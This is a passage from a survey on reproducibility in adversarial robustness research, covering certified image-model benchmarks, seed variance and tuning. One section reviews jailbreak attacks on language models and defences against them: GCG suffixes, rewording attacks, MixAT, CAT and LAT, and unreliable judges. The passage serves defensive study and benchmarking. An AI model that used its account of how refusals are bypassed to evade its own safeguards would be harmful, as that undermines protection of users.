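The table compares the certified accuracy of an improved 2021 version of IBP with that of the best newer method in each setting. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and its limits are on a scale from 0 to 1. The leads are in percentage points.

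| Dataset and limit | IBP, published | IBP, retrained | Best newer method, published | Best newer method, retrained | Published lead | Retrained lead | Lead over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.26% | 98.39% | 98.52% | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.62% | 93.95% | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
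| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% | 8.22 | 7.91 | 7.62 |

In every setting, IBP improved and the newer methods' lead shrank, with IBP gaining more than three points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At the larger limits on MNIST and CIFAR-10, more than two-thirds of the lead disappeared in the main results. The remaining lead there could be due to chance, because the averages over three seeds differ by 0.08 points on MNIST and 0.33 on CIFAR-10, while individual seeds vary by about 0.1 and 0.3.

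However, the newer methods kept most of their advantage of eight points or more on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. The abstract's statement that the claimed advantage of recent methods "drops significantly" is much truer where the advantage was originally small.

### Tuning, code and chance

In one case, Mao and colleagues compared the effect of their code with that of their tuning. With the published settings for IBP on MNIST at 0.3, their code scored 93.18%, compared with the published 93.10%. Better settings raised the score to 93.80%. Tuning therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, though the researchers warn that the two effects depend on each other and can't be cleanly separated.

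The code mattered far more in another test. Mao and colleagues compared CTBench's code with the code that MTL-IBP's developers had published, using a smaller five-layer network. With the older code, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 81.81% and MTL-IBP reached 91.45%, a lead of 9.64 points. With CTBench's code, IBP reached 92.88% and MTL-IBP 92.49%, so the older method was slightly ahead. Either result could have seemed like a fair comparison, because each used a single codebase for both methods.

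The retrained scores have weaknesses too. Mao and colleagues appear to have tuned hyperparameters on the same images they used for the final scores. For IBP, they list results for several strengths of L1 regularisation, and the strength they chose has the highest certified accuracy, or ties for it, in every setting. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the chosen strength gave 55.99% but averaged only 55.32 ± 0.68% over three seeds, so some of the apparent gain from tuning is luck.

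Luck also raised the published scores, because the earlier papers reported the best of three training seeds. Comparing those scores with the retrained averages over three seeds understates how much the old methods improved. For IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the retrained average was 34.99%, almost the same as the published 34.97%.

Clean accuracy is another reason for caution, because on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it fell after retraining for five of the six certified methods. For CROWN-IBP, a refinement of IBP, it dropped from 71.52% to 67.60%. Only IBP improved in both clean and certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy, so part of the gain at this limit comes from giving up some clean accuracy.

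### Weighing the two designs

RobustBench takes far less computing to run than CTBench. Adding a model takes hours of computing, and the model's developers do the training. Based on the times Mao and colleagues report, one run of each of the six certified methods in all five settings took about 980 GPU hours, half for training and half for verification, and the search for good settings took more time. This was feasible only because the networks were small. A single run of the largest network in the 2023 rebuild took more GPU time than all 30 of those runs, although on different hardware.

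A retraining benchmark for adversarial training could use a smaller network such as WRN-28-10, but its conclusions might not apply to larger networks. In DeepMind's runs with extra photographs, for example, CutMix helped only the larger network.

A retraining benchmark also goes out of date because updating it takes so much computation. Mao and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark of certified methods because its best score on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 51%, when recent methods had passed 62%. Anyone adding a new method to CTBench has to tune it as carefully as the existing ones, and may have to retune those as well if the new method uses a better training schedule.

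RobustBench leaves tuning to each group. The people who know a method best choose its settings, but a group with more computing power can try more of them, and the ranking doesn't record how many it tried. CTBench makes the tuning budgets more equal, though not completely. Newer methods have more settings, so searching each one gives them more chances to find a good combination. Their lead shrank despite this advantage, which makes that result more convincing.

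Results from retraining depend heavily on the skill of the people who do it. In CTBench, CROWN-IBP scored 32.59% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, below the published 33.38%. Its average over three seeds was 32.49 ± 0.18%, so bad luck with the seeds is unlikely to explain the gap. The common schedule or code may suit CROWN-IBP less well than its original setup did, but a reader who saw only CTBench would attribute the lower score to the method.

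Mao and Vechev may also have a conflict of interest, because they helped develop TAPS and a related method, STAPS. The results show little sign of favouritism, since MTL-IBP, which another group developed, has the highest certified accuracy in all three CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet settings.

CTBench gives stronger evidence than RobustBench about whether a new training method is better than an old one, because it holds most other settings constant. But it cannot replace RobustBench as a check on published models. The people retraining a method may never find the settings that made it work, so a retrained network that scores badly doesn't show that the original checkpoint was weak.

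### Newer tools for testing defences

*EasyRobust* (2025) is a PyTorch library that combines data augmentations, attacks, model architectures and robustness tests. Shared code like this removes some accidental differences between papers, but the CTBench comparison of two codebases shows that it is not enough if the code favours one method.

Talluri's AUTO-ART adds an automated testing tool with more than 50 attacks and 28 defence modules. Before running computationally intensive attacks, it screens models for gradient masking with FOSC, the measure that Li and colleagues used to detect unstable TRADES models. Talluri reports that the screening was right for 92% of the configurations it flagged. A separate measure, about 30 times faster than the attack it replaces, ranked CIFAR-10 models much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81. A correlation of 0.81 means that up to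 about one pair of models in ten is in the wrong order, so the measure could identify very weak models but could not reliably show which of two similarly robust models is stronger.

The evidence for AUTO-ART's broader claims is thin. It comes from one independent researcher, Talluri, whose survey of the field covers nine sources and contains at least one mistake. Talluri writes that AutoAttack exposed overestimates of more than ten points in most cases, but Croce and Hein found them in 13 of 49 models without random components. The reported validation also uses models from RobustBench. A faster test of existing checkpoints would help catch inflated scores, but it would not show whether another group could train those models again.

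## Adversarial training of language models

RobustBench can rank image classifiers because every attacker faces the same limit on how much they can change an image, and every image has a correct label. With language models, a user can type anything and the model answers in free text, so researchers must first decide what counts as an attack and as a failure.

In most studies, the attacker starts with a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and looks for a version that the model answers, called a jailbreak. The attacker may reword the request or add text to it. Adversarial training is meant to make the model refuse every version. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer, so lower is better. A judge labels which answers are harmful. The judge is usually another language model, because a large test produces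 far more text than people can read.

### Training on attacked requests

The usual training data consist of harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y_s$, normally a refusal. For each request, an attack searches for the altered version $\hat x$ that makes the harmful answer most likely. In *MixAT* (2025), the loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\hat y \mid \hat x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid u)\big]$$

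where $P_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to an answer. Lowering the loss makes the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary prompts $u$ and their normal answers $y$. Without it, a model could do well by refusing everything.

Searching for attacks in text is slow because words, unlike colour values, cannot change by small amounts. One standard attack, GCG, adds a string to the request and improves it piece by piece. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG by default uses 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per request, compared with ten of each for the usual PGD attack on an image. R2D2, an early method that trained on GCG attacks, needed more than 100 GPU-hours for a seven-billion-parameter model.

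Continuous adversarial training (CAT) avoids searching for adversarial text. A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and CAT runs PGD on those numbers. It limits the change $\delta$ to $\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of $\delta$. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead changes the numbers computed in the model's hidden layers. The altered numbers usually don't correspond to any real text, so the model mostly trains against attacks that no user could type.

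The limit $\varepsilon$ is also harder to compare across models than 8/255 is, because embeddings differ in scale. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes a simplified model theoretically and predicts strong robustness when the embedding matrix stretches its inputs neither too much nor too little.

MixAT combines both kinds of attack. It first rewords the harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. A setting $\alpha$ gives the probability that a batch starts from reworded requests instead of the originals. The MixAT team tested each model with several attacks and counted a request as lost if any of them succeeded, the rule that AutoAttack applies to images. These are the results for Zephyr-7B:

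| Training | Rewording attack | GCG | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Reworded requests only | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| CAT, retrained | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

The last column covers harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. R2D2 and the model trained only on reworded requests each resist the attack they were trained on but remain vulnerable to the other. MixAT is much more robust overall, but it refuses a quarter of the harmless prompts, and on Llama-3-8B it refuses 60%.

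### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, argue that language model research is losing practices that made image results trustworthy, such as precise limits on the attack, standard datasets, access to model weights and public rankings. Even with these practices, independent tests broke more than 50 published image defences.

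For image models, an unlimited attack used to be a simple way to check an evaluation. An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace it with a different picture, so if a defence still seems to work, it must be making the attack fail for some reason other than robustness. Attacks on language models usually have no limit on the prompt, but in early 2025 automated attacks still failed on many requests to undefended models, and human attackers did better. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attack was weak.

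Schwinn and colleagues also expect fewer independent tests, because breaking a language model takes much more computation and manual work. Many studies attack commercial models, whose owners can change them at any time. For example, *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports that GCG's success rate against OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5% after the attack prompts became public, probably because of safety patches. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a patch made the model more robust or added a filter in front of it.

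Reported robustness also depends on how a benchmark defines harm. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers do not train their models to avoid it. A combined score therefore reflects both a model's resistance to attack and its developer's policy.

Schwinn and colleagues propose studying narrow problems that researchers can score without a judge. One test could ask whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which is much easier to detect than harm in general. In another, developers would train a model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would know that a successful prompt exists, so an attack that failed to find one would be weak. They also recommend open models, research access to fixed versions of commercial models, and public rankings with shared code. They ask reviewers to value comparability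 above record scores.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simplified objectives may miss the harms that matter. Real attackers face whole systems, with filters and monitoring around the model, and may exploit weaknesses outside the model. Image classifiers that resisted small bounded changes still failed when the colours or the weather in a picture changed. People, not automated attacks, discovered that simple rewording could get past most leading language models. Research on small open models may also become outdated as capabilities advance.

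Schwinn and colleagues answer that narrow studies should complement realistic ones, not replace them. Their proposal seems strongest for comparing attacks, since the hidden-trigger test distinguishes attacks that fail because they are weak from those that fail because the model is robust. It is less convincing for defences, because successfully training a model never to use slurs is weak evidence that it would refuse to help someone build a weapon.

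### Different scores for one unchanged model

Beyer and colleagues measured how much ordinary programming choices affect attack success. They ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 harmful requests and varied the setup around the model. The chat template is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and the system message contains standing instructions.

| Setup | Attack success |
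|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's template, strict filter on the attack text, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Template from the Hugging Face library | 85% |
| Filter from a widely used GCG program | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed in the attack text | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

With only 100 requests, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the 30-point drop without a system message is too large for that. On an older model, Llama-2-7B, failing to account for an invisible space at the start of each answer cut attack success from 91% to 63%. The program gave no error, so researchers could easily have mistaken the lower success rate for robustness.

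Chatbots normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Most robustness tests take the most likely word every time, which can make a model look safer than it is in use. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), models switched between refusing and complying on 7.8% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 19.4% at temperature 1. A test with one answer per prompt misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Running the same model through an online service instead of locally had a smaller effect, changing attack success by at most 1 to 3 points in *JailbreakBench*.

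The length of the answer also affects the score, but researchers follow no common rule. Some cut every answer at a fixed length, while Beyer and colleagues recommend judging the whole answer.

Test sets are small too, and some papers use only 40 or 50 requests. Even with 150 requests, if an attack succeeds on 75, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

### Errors by the judge

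The choice of judge can change the score more than most of these settings. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human labels on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%, so the same answers could make a model look very safe or very unsafe depending on the judge.

A judge can be stricter with some models than with others, which can change how the models rank. Beyer and colleagues applied two common judges to 5.27 million answers from 25 models and found that the gap between their scores varied widely, reaching 24 points for some models and 25 for some attacks. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the writing style of answers could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 points. This is a particular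 problem for adversarial training, which changes how a model writes its answers.

Beyer and colleagues also re-examined a published comparison of two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. With an automated judge, o1 resisted about 87.5% of them and Claude 78.9%, figures the researchers read off a chart. With human checking, the rates were 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

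Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, 100 attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time, even if the model never complies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack of this kind had the highest reported success rate in one comparison and the lowest after correction for false alarms.

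That study collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful. The human labelers considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, though the paper's text assigns the percentages to the wrong groups. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than guessing. The selection left out most clear refusals, which are easy to judge, so accuracy on all answers would be higher. On some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong.

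### Retrained defences

Direct comparisons between a published defence and a retrained copy are rare. The main results in *MixAT* include three, although the comparison was not the purpose of the study. Some rows carry labels that appear to mean downloaded files, and others a label that appears to mean retraining by the MixAT team. The figures are success rates for any attack:

| Defence | Model | Downloaded | Retrained |
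|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | Zephyr-7B | 70.0% | 67.5% |
| LAT | Llama-3-8B | 40.0% | 67.5% |
| PAT, a trained text placed before the prompt | Llama-3-8B | 72.5% | 82.5% |

All the scores are multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests a test of 40 requests. If so, the CAT models differ by one request, and the ten-point gap for PAT could be chance. The LAT gap of 27.5 points, or 11 requests, is probably real. The retrained LAT model also answered more harmless prompts, 84.4% compared with 63.6%, but scored 15 points lower on easy science questions. The two LAT models therefore have different trade-offs, perhaps because their settings differed.

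The choice of LAT model affects the paper's main claim. According to the abstract, attacks succeed more than 50% of the time against earlier defences, which is true of the retrained LAT model but not of the downloaded one.

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) retrained Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content. Circuit Breakers is not strictly adversarial training, but the case shows how a released model can differ from what its recipe produces. On MT-Bench, a test of general answer quality, the undefended Llama-3-8B scored 6.44, the public Circuit Breakers model 7.20 and the retrained one 6.24.

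The public model scored higher because it failed to stop in 75% of its answers and invented further turns of conversation, and the judge rewarded the extra length. In one coding task, the public and undefended models wrote identical code, but the judge gave the public model 9 out of 10 and the undefended model 5. A changed setting for the marker that ends an answer probably caused the failure to stop. The retrained model kept the original marker and never showed this fault. Wertheizer and colleagues report that it also reproduced the defence's low attack success, so retraining here supported the safety claim and removed a false gain in quality.

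Results from rebuilt attacks can be just as uncertain. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reports that the scores of four rebuilt attacks differed from the original scores by +0.4, +4.9, +13.5 and −6.3 points, although the new code followed the original code closely. A defence could therefore seem stronger or weaker when tested with a rebuilt attack than with the original.

### Which image findings carry over

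There is direct evidence that run-to-run variation also affects language models, at least with ordinary safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 75 base models with one billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with different random seeds, which produced 150 models.

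Two models built on the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. Repeating one pretraining run with its original seed raised this only to 0.844, so even the re-run did not reproduce the same weaknesses. The most effective attack template on one model was also the most effective on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that did not.

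Estimating a data recipe's average failure rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Comparing one model from each of two recipes ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Most groups that test a defence start from one public base model, so only the safety training varies. Based on how the study divided the variance, safety training alone would contribute a standard error of roughly two points, though adversarial training might vary more or less than this.

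*AnchorRep* provides some evidence that changing a single setting can alter results. Its defence pushes a model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained Mistral-7B with four strengths of this push. Attack success stayed at or below 2% at all four strengths, but refusals of borderline prompts rose by between 4.1 and 76.4 points over the undefended model. Unlike weight decay in image classifiers, the strength of the push hardly affected robustness, so a group that reported only attack success would miss the difference in refusals. The paper also gives two learning rates for its Mistral model, 0.00005 in the text and 0.000075 in a table, so anyone rebuilding the model has to guess which one to use.

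The findings from image models about weight decay, weight averaging, robust overfitting and the collapse of single-step training apply to language models only by analogy. They may not transfer unchanged, because the image recipes train a network from scratch, often for hundreds of epochs, while R2D2 and similar methods briefly fine-tune a model that has already finished its main training.

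## How large a gain must be and what to report

A new training method can beat an older one by half a point without being better. The new model may have had a luckier random seed, the 10,000 test images may happen to suit it, or its developers may have tuned it more carefully than the baseline. Researchers can estimate how much the seed and the choice of test images affect the result. Unequal tuning is harder to deal with because it shifts every run in the same direction, so more runs do not reveal it.

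### Random seeds

If the scores of a recipe have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a group trains two equally good recipes $n$ times each, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The table uses a $\sigma$ of about 0.25 points, based on the ten-run baselines of Gowal and colleagues. The third column gives the gap that chance alone would exceed one time in 20, and the last column gives the true gain that a comparison of this size would detect four times in five.

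| Runs of each method | Standard deviation of the difference | Gap that chance exceeds 1 time in 20 | True gain detected 4 times in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

A gap of less than about 0.7 points between two single runs is therefore unremarkable. Detecting a true gain of half a point takes about four runs of each method if $\sigma$ is known, or five or six if it must be estimated from the same runs. Detecting a quarter-point gain takes about 16 runs of each method.

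The standard deviation of 0.25 comes from one architecture, WRN-28-10, and with only ten runs, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.46. Pang and colleagues measured 0.24 and 0.10 with five runs each on WRN-34-10, and DeepMind later measured 0.39 for one recipe with weight averaging. At 0.39, two single runs have to differ by about 1.1 points before the gap is unusual. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, since the true standard deviation could be half the measured value or six times as large.

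Keeping the better of two runs raises the reported score by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ on average, or 0.14 points, if the score used for selection tracks the final score. The advantage is smaller with a small validation set, and it cancels out when both methods get two runs.

These formulas assume that scores cluster around an average, which is wrong for recipes that sometimes fail abruptly. For example, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two defences meant to stop people from retraining a published language model to be harmful. RepNoise had done better in two attack settings with one seed, so the researchers repeated those two with more seeds. The table shows the harmfulness score after the attack, where lower is better.

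| Attack setting | Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Learning rate 0.00005 | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise beat BECON by more than 11 points with the first seed but lost with the other two. On average, the two defences are almost level in the second setting. The extra seeds were run only for the comparisons that BECON had lost, so they cannot show whether BECON would still win the other comparisons with different seeds.

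Certified robustness can vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds and a gap of 83% between the best and the worst. That can't be typical of certified training, because CTBench found variation of well under one point in most settings. But nobody can tell from a single run how much a recipe's results vary between seeds.

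### The test images

A model with 55% robust accuracy on 10,000 images has a sampling error of $\sqrt{0.55\times0.45/10{,}000}$, or about 0.5 points. If two such models were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the difference between their scores would have an error of 0.70 points.

Researchers nearly always test both models on the same images, which reduces the error. An image that is hard for both models lowers both scores and drops out of the difference. Only the images on which one model succeeds and the other fails matter. If the new model alone is right on a share $b$ of the $n$ test images, and the old model alone on a share $c$, then

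$$\text{gain} = b-c, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, under attack, the new model correctly classifies 550 images that the old one gets wrong, and the old one correctly classifies 500 that the new one gets wrong. The gain is 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.32, so even this comparison leaves real doubt about which model is better.

The error depends on how often the models disagree. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network many times, and two runs gave different answers on about 10.7% of test images. Disagreement is probably more common under attack. DeepMind's comparison of three snapshots from one run implies that each pair differed on at least 18% of images, which gives an error of at least 0.42 points. Papers rarely publish results for each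 image, so readers usually can't calculate this error themselves.

Adding this error in full to the run-to-run variation would largely count the same chance variation twice. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, proved that the variance of test scores between runs overstates, on average, the variance in how well the networks would do on unlimited new images. For ordinary networks trained to convergence, the true variance was about 20 times smaller, so the standard deviation was about 4.5 times smaller. Most of the variation between seeds came from which test images each network happened to get right.

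The figures from Summers and Dinneen fit this account. If two runs disagree on 10.7% of images, they should typically differ by 0.33 points. The measured spread of their runs, 0.26 points, implies a typical difference of 0.37 points.

A seed that scores well on one test set often does not produce a better network. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that the correlation between a seed's scores on two test sets was only 3.1% in Jordan's experiments. For certified robustness, the same paper found correlations of 96.3% and 45.5% on its own datasets, so some of those networks really were much better than others. Adversarial training may lie between these cases, because robust accuracy can vary a lot from one epoch to the next.

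### Unequal tuning

Picking the best of many settings produces an apparent gain even when they all perform equally well. With $\sigma$ at 0.25 points, the best of 10 equivalent settings will score about 0.38 points above the average, and the best of 20 about 0.47. Choosing the setting on validation images and reporting its test score removes most of this bias, if Jordan's finding carries over to adversarial training.

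Differences in training settings can matter more than variation between runs. Changing the weight decay alone changed the robust accuracy of plain PGD training by almost six points. If two methods are trained with different settings, repeating the runs measures the gap between them more precisely but doesn't remove the part caused by the settings.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, proposed an extra loss term, SDI, that widens the gap between the probability of the correct class and those of the other classes. They tested it with more care than most, tuning its strength on validation data, retraining the older methods with their own learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and running everything with three seeds. On WRN-34-10, TRADES scored 53.07 ± 0.13% under AutoAttack, and TRADES with SDI scored 54.21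 ± 0.07%.

The gain of 1.14 points is more than five times what seeds would explain, even if the true spread is 0.25 points rather than the smaller values Fakorede and colleagues measured. SDI almost certainly helps within this training setup. But their TRADES baseline is 0.87 points below the five-run average of 53.94 ± 0.10% that Pang and colleagues reported for the same network, loss and weight decay. Seeds cannot explain that gap either. One known difference is that Fakorede and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90, while the default recipe in the 2020 audit lowered it at 100 and 105.

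SDI leads the stronger TRADES baseline by only 0.27 points. It might also add a point to that recipe, or it might partly make up for a weaker schedule. Someone would have to add SDI to the stronger recipe to find out.

### D2R and the retrained TRADES

*D2R* (2025) shows how hard it can be to interpret a new result. Its method extends LBGAT, one of a family of defences in which a second network helps guide the one being trained, and adds two regularisation terms to the loss. With WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it reached 54.65% accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper lists 53.40% for TRADES and 52.23% for LBGAT, so the apparent gains are 1.25 and 2.42 points.

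The older scores in *D2R* seem to come from another paper, because they match those in *LAS-AT* (2022) to the last digit. That would be almost impossible if the D2R group had retrained the models. *LAS-AT* describes its baselines as following their original papers, and it tested every model with a perturbation limit of 8/255. *D2R* gives a slightly lower limit of 0.031.

Lowering the perturbation limit from 8/255 to 0.031 should raise measured accuracy by between 0.3 and 0.4 points. A TRADES model loses about 31 points of accuracy as the limit goes from zero to 8/255, or about four points per colour level on average, and 0.031 is 0.095 of a level below 8/255. The retrained TRADES models of Pang and colleagues fit this estimate, since their five-run average was 0.34 points higher at 0.031 than at 8/255, although the training limit changed as well.

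The table puts D2R beside the published scores for TRADES on the same network.

| Model | Weight decay | Limit | Runs | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, Pang and colleagues, original weight decay | 0.0002 | 8/255 | 1 | 51.54% |
| TRADES, Fakorede and colleagues | 0.0005 | 8/255 | 3 | 53.07 ± 0.13% |
| TRADES, released by Zhang and colleagues | 0.0002 | 0.031 | 1 | 53.08% |
| TRADES, *LAS-AT* | as in the original | 8/255 | not stated | 53.40% |
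| TRADES, Pang and colleagues | 0.0005 | 8/255 | 5 | 53.94 ± 0.10% |
| TRADES, Pang and colleagues | 0.0005 | 0.031 | 5 | 54.28 ± 0.24% |
| *D2R* | not stated | 0.031 | not stated | 54.65% |

D2R beats the TRADES average at 0.031, the closest comparison, by 0.37 points. A single new run of TRADES would typically differ from that average by 0.26 points, and one of the published TRADES runs scored 54.64%. If 54.65% is the score of a single D2R run, it is no evidence of an improvement over well-tuned TRADES. The case would be somewhat stronger if 54.65% were an average over several runs, or if D2R used 0.031 only for training and was tested at 8/255, where its lead would be 0.71 points.

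The D2R terms may still be useful. The paper includes an ablation that adds the parts of the method step by step, which is better evidence for them than the comparison with copied scores. It also links to code, and copying baseline scores is common practice. But the paper does not state the weight decay, the number of epochs, the number of runs or whether it used a validation set, and readers need all four to judge a lead of about a point. Five runs each of D2R and TRADES, with the same settings and limit, would probably show whether the lead is real.

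### GPU arithmetic and software versions

Fixing the random seed does not make two training runs identical. Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) divides long sums among many small units, and some fast routines add the partial results in whatever order they arrive.

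Summers and Dinneen measured how much each source of randomness matters by varying one at a time, with 100 training runs for each. They used ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with a 14-layer ResNet that reached about 90% accuracy.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 |
| Random crops and flips | 0.23 |
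| Only the GPU routines (Nvidia's cuDNN library) | 0.22 |
| One initial weight, by the smallest possible amount | 0.21 |
| All sources of randomness | 0.26 |

Any one of the effects in the first four rows produces nearly the full variation by itself, whereas all four would combine to only about 0.47 points if they were additive. This happens because training magnifies tiny differences. Two runs that differed by a single bit in one weight were 0.18 points apart in accuracy after one epoch and 10.42 points apart after three. They finished at 90.0% and 90.12%.

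Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found that the standard deviation across runs with fixed seeds was 74% of that across runs with different seeds. They concluded that the GPU is the main source of the randomness. Experiments by Summers and Dinneen suggest instead that almost any small disturbance would have had a similar effect.

Researchers can switch off the variable routines. In *Impact of GPU uncertainty on the training of predictive deep neural networks* (2021), 12 runs with the same starting values on the same GPU gave identical losses once cuDNN was off. The added time depends on the network. Summers and Dinneen report an increase of about 15%, while *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports an increase from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds for a small network that processes graphs.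 Without the deterministic setting, 1,000 training runs of that small network produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

Exact repeatability helps with debugging, because any change in the result must come from a change in the code. It adds no evidence for a method, though, because repeating the same run doesn't show how much the result depends on the seed.

A software update that only changes the rounding should act like a new seed, but one that changes a default, such as how a library initialises weights or resizes images, can shift every run in the same direction. RobustBench's organisers saw clean accuracy change by up to 0.16 points between versions, from the testing stage alone. The experiments on GPU routines used ordinary training, and adversarial training could be more or less sensitive. DeepMind's ten-run spread already includes any such effect on its own hardware, so there is no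 need to add another allowance for it.

### Practices and the failures they prevent

Most of the failures in published comparisons have a fairly specific remedy.

| Practice | Failure it prevents | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning budgets, with the number of trials reported | A better weight decay looks like a better method | Many runs |
| Separate validation images for choosing settings and checkpoints | A lucky choice inflates the test score | Very little |
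| Several seeds, with every score listed | The next seed reverses the ranking, or an average hides failed runs | One full run per seed |
| Ablation that starts from a strong baseline | The new loss gets the credit for other changes | One run per part |
| Released code and configuration files | The paper omits or misstates a setting | Some working time |
| Released training data and logs | A rebuild uses different images, or nobody can tell where it went wrong | Storage |
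| Frozen software versions | A changed default shifts the result | Very little |
| Independent rebuild | The description has gaps that its authors can't see | At least one run by another group |

Researchers should measure a tuning budget in trials rather than hours, and tune the ordinary settings as well as the new ones. A group that tries five strengths for a new loss term could also try five values of weight decay, or of the TRADES weight β, for the baseline. This prevents the common case in which only the new method is tuned and the old one keeps the settings from its original paper. The comparison is still not perfectly fair, because researchers may have already spent years tuning the older method.

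Ablations need a strong baseline because gains shrink as a recipe improves. A loss term that adds two points to a poorly tuned model may add nothing to a well-tuned one. Other parts, like CutMix, help only in combination with others, so a useful ablation also removes each part in turn from the finished recipe.

More papers should publish a log of the loss and validation accuracy at every epoch, so that another group can compare its rebuild with the original while training is still running. With such a log, the group that fell 3.7 points short in 2023 could have looked for the epoch where the two runs separated, instead of comparing only the final scores. A persistent gap later in training would be much more informative than a gap in the first few epochs, since two nearly identical runs were ten points apart after three epochs.

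Frozen software and released code also preserve mistakes, such as a batch normalisation fault, so re-runs can agree on a wrong result. A colleague in the same group who did not write the original code could check for such mistakes before publication by rebuilding the method independently on a small network.

### What a long run can afford

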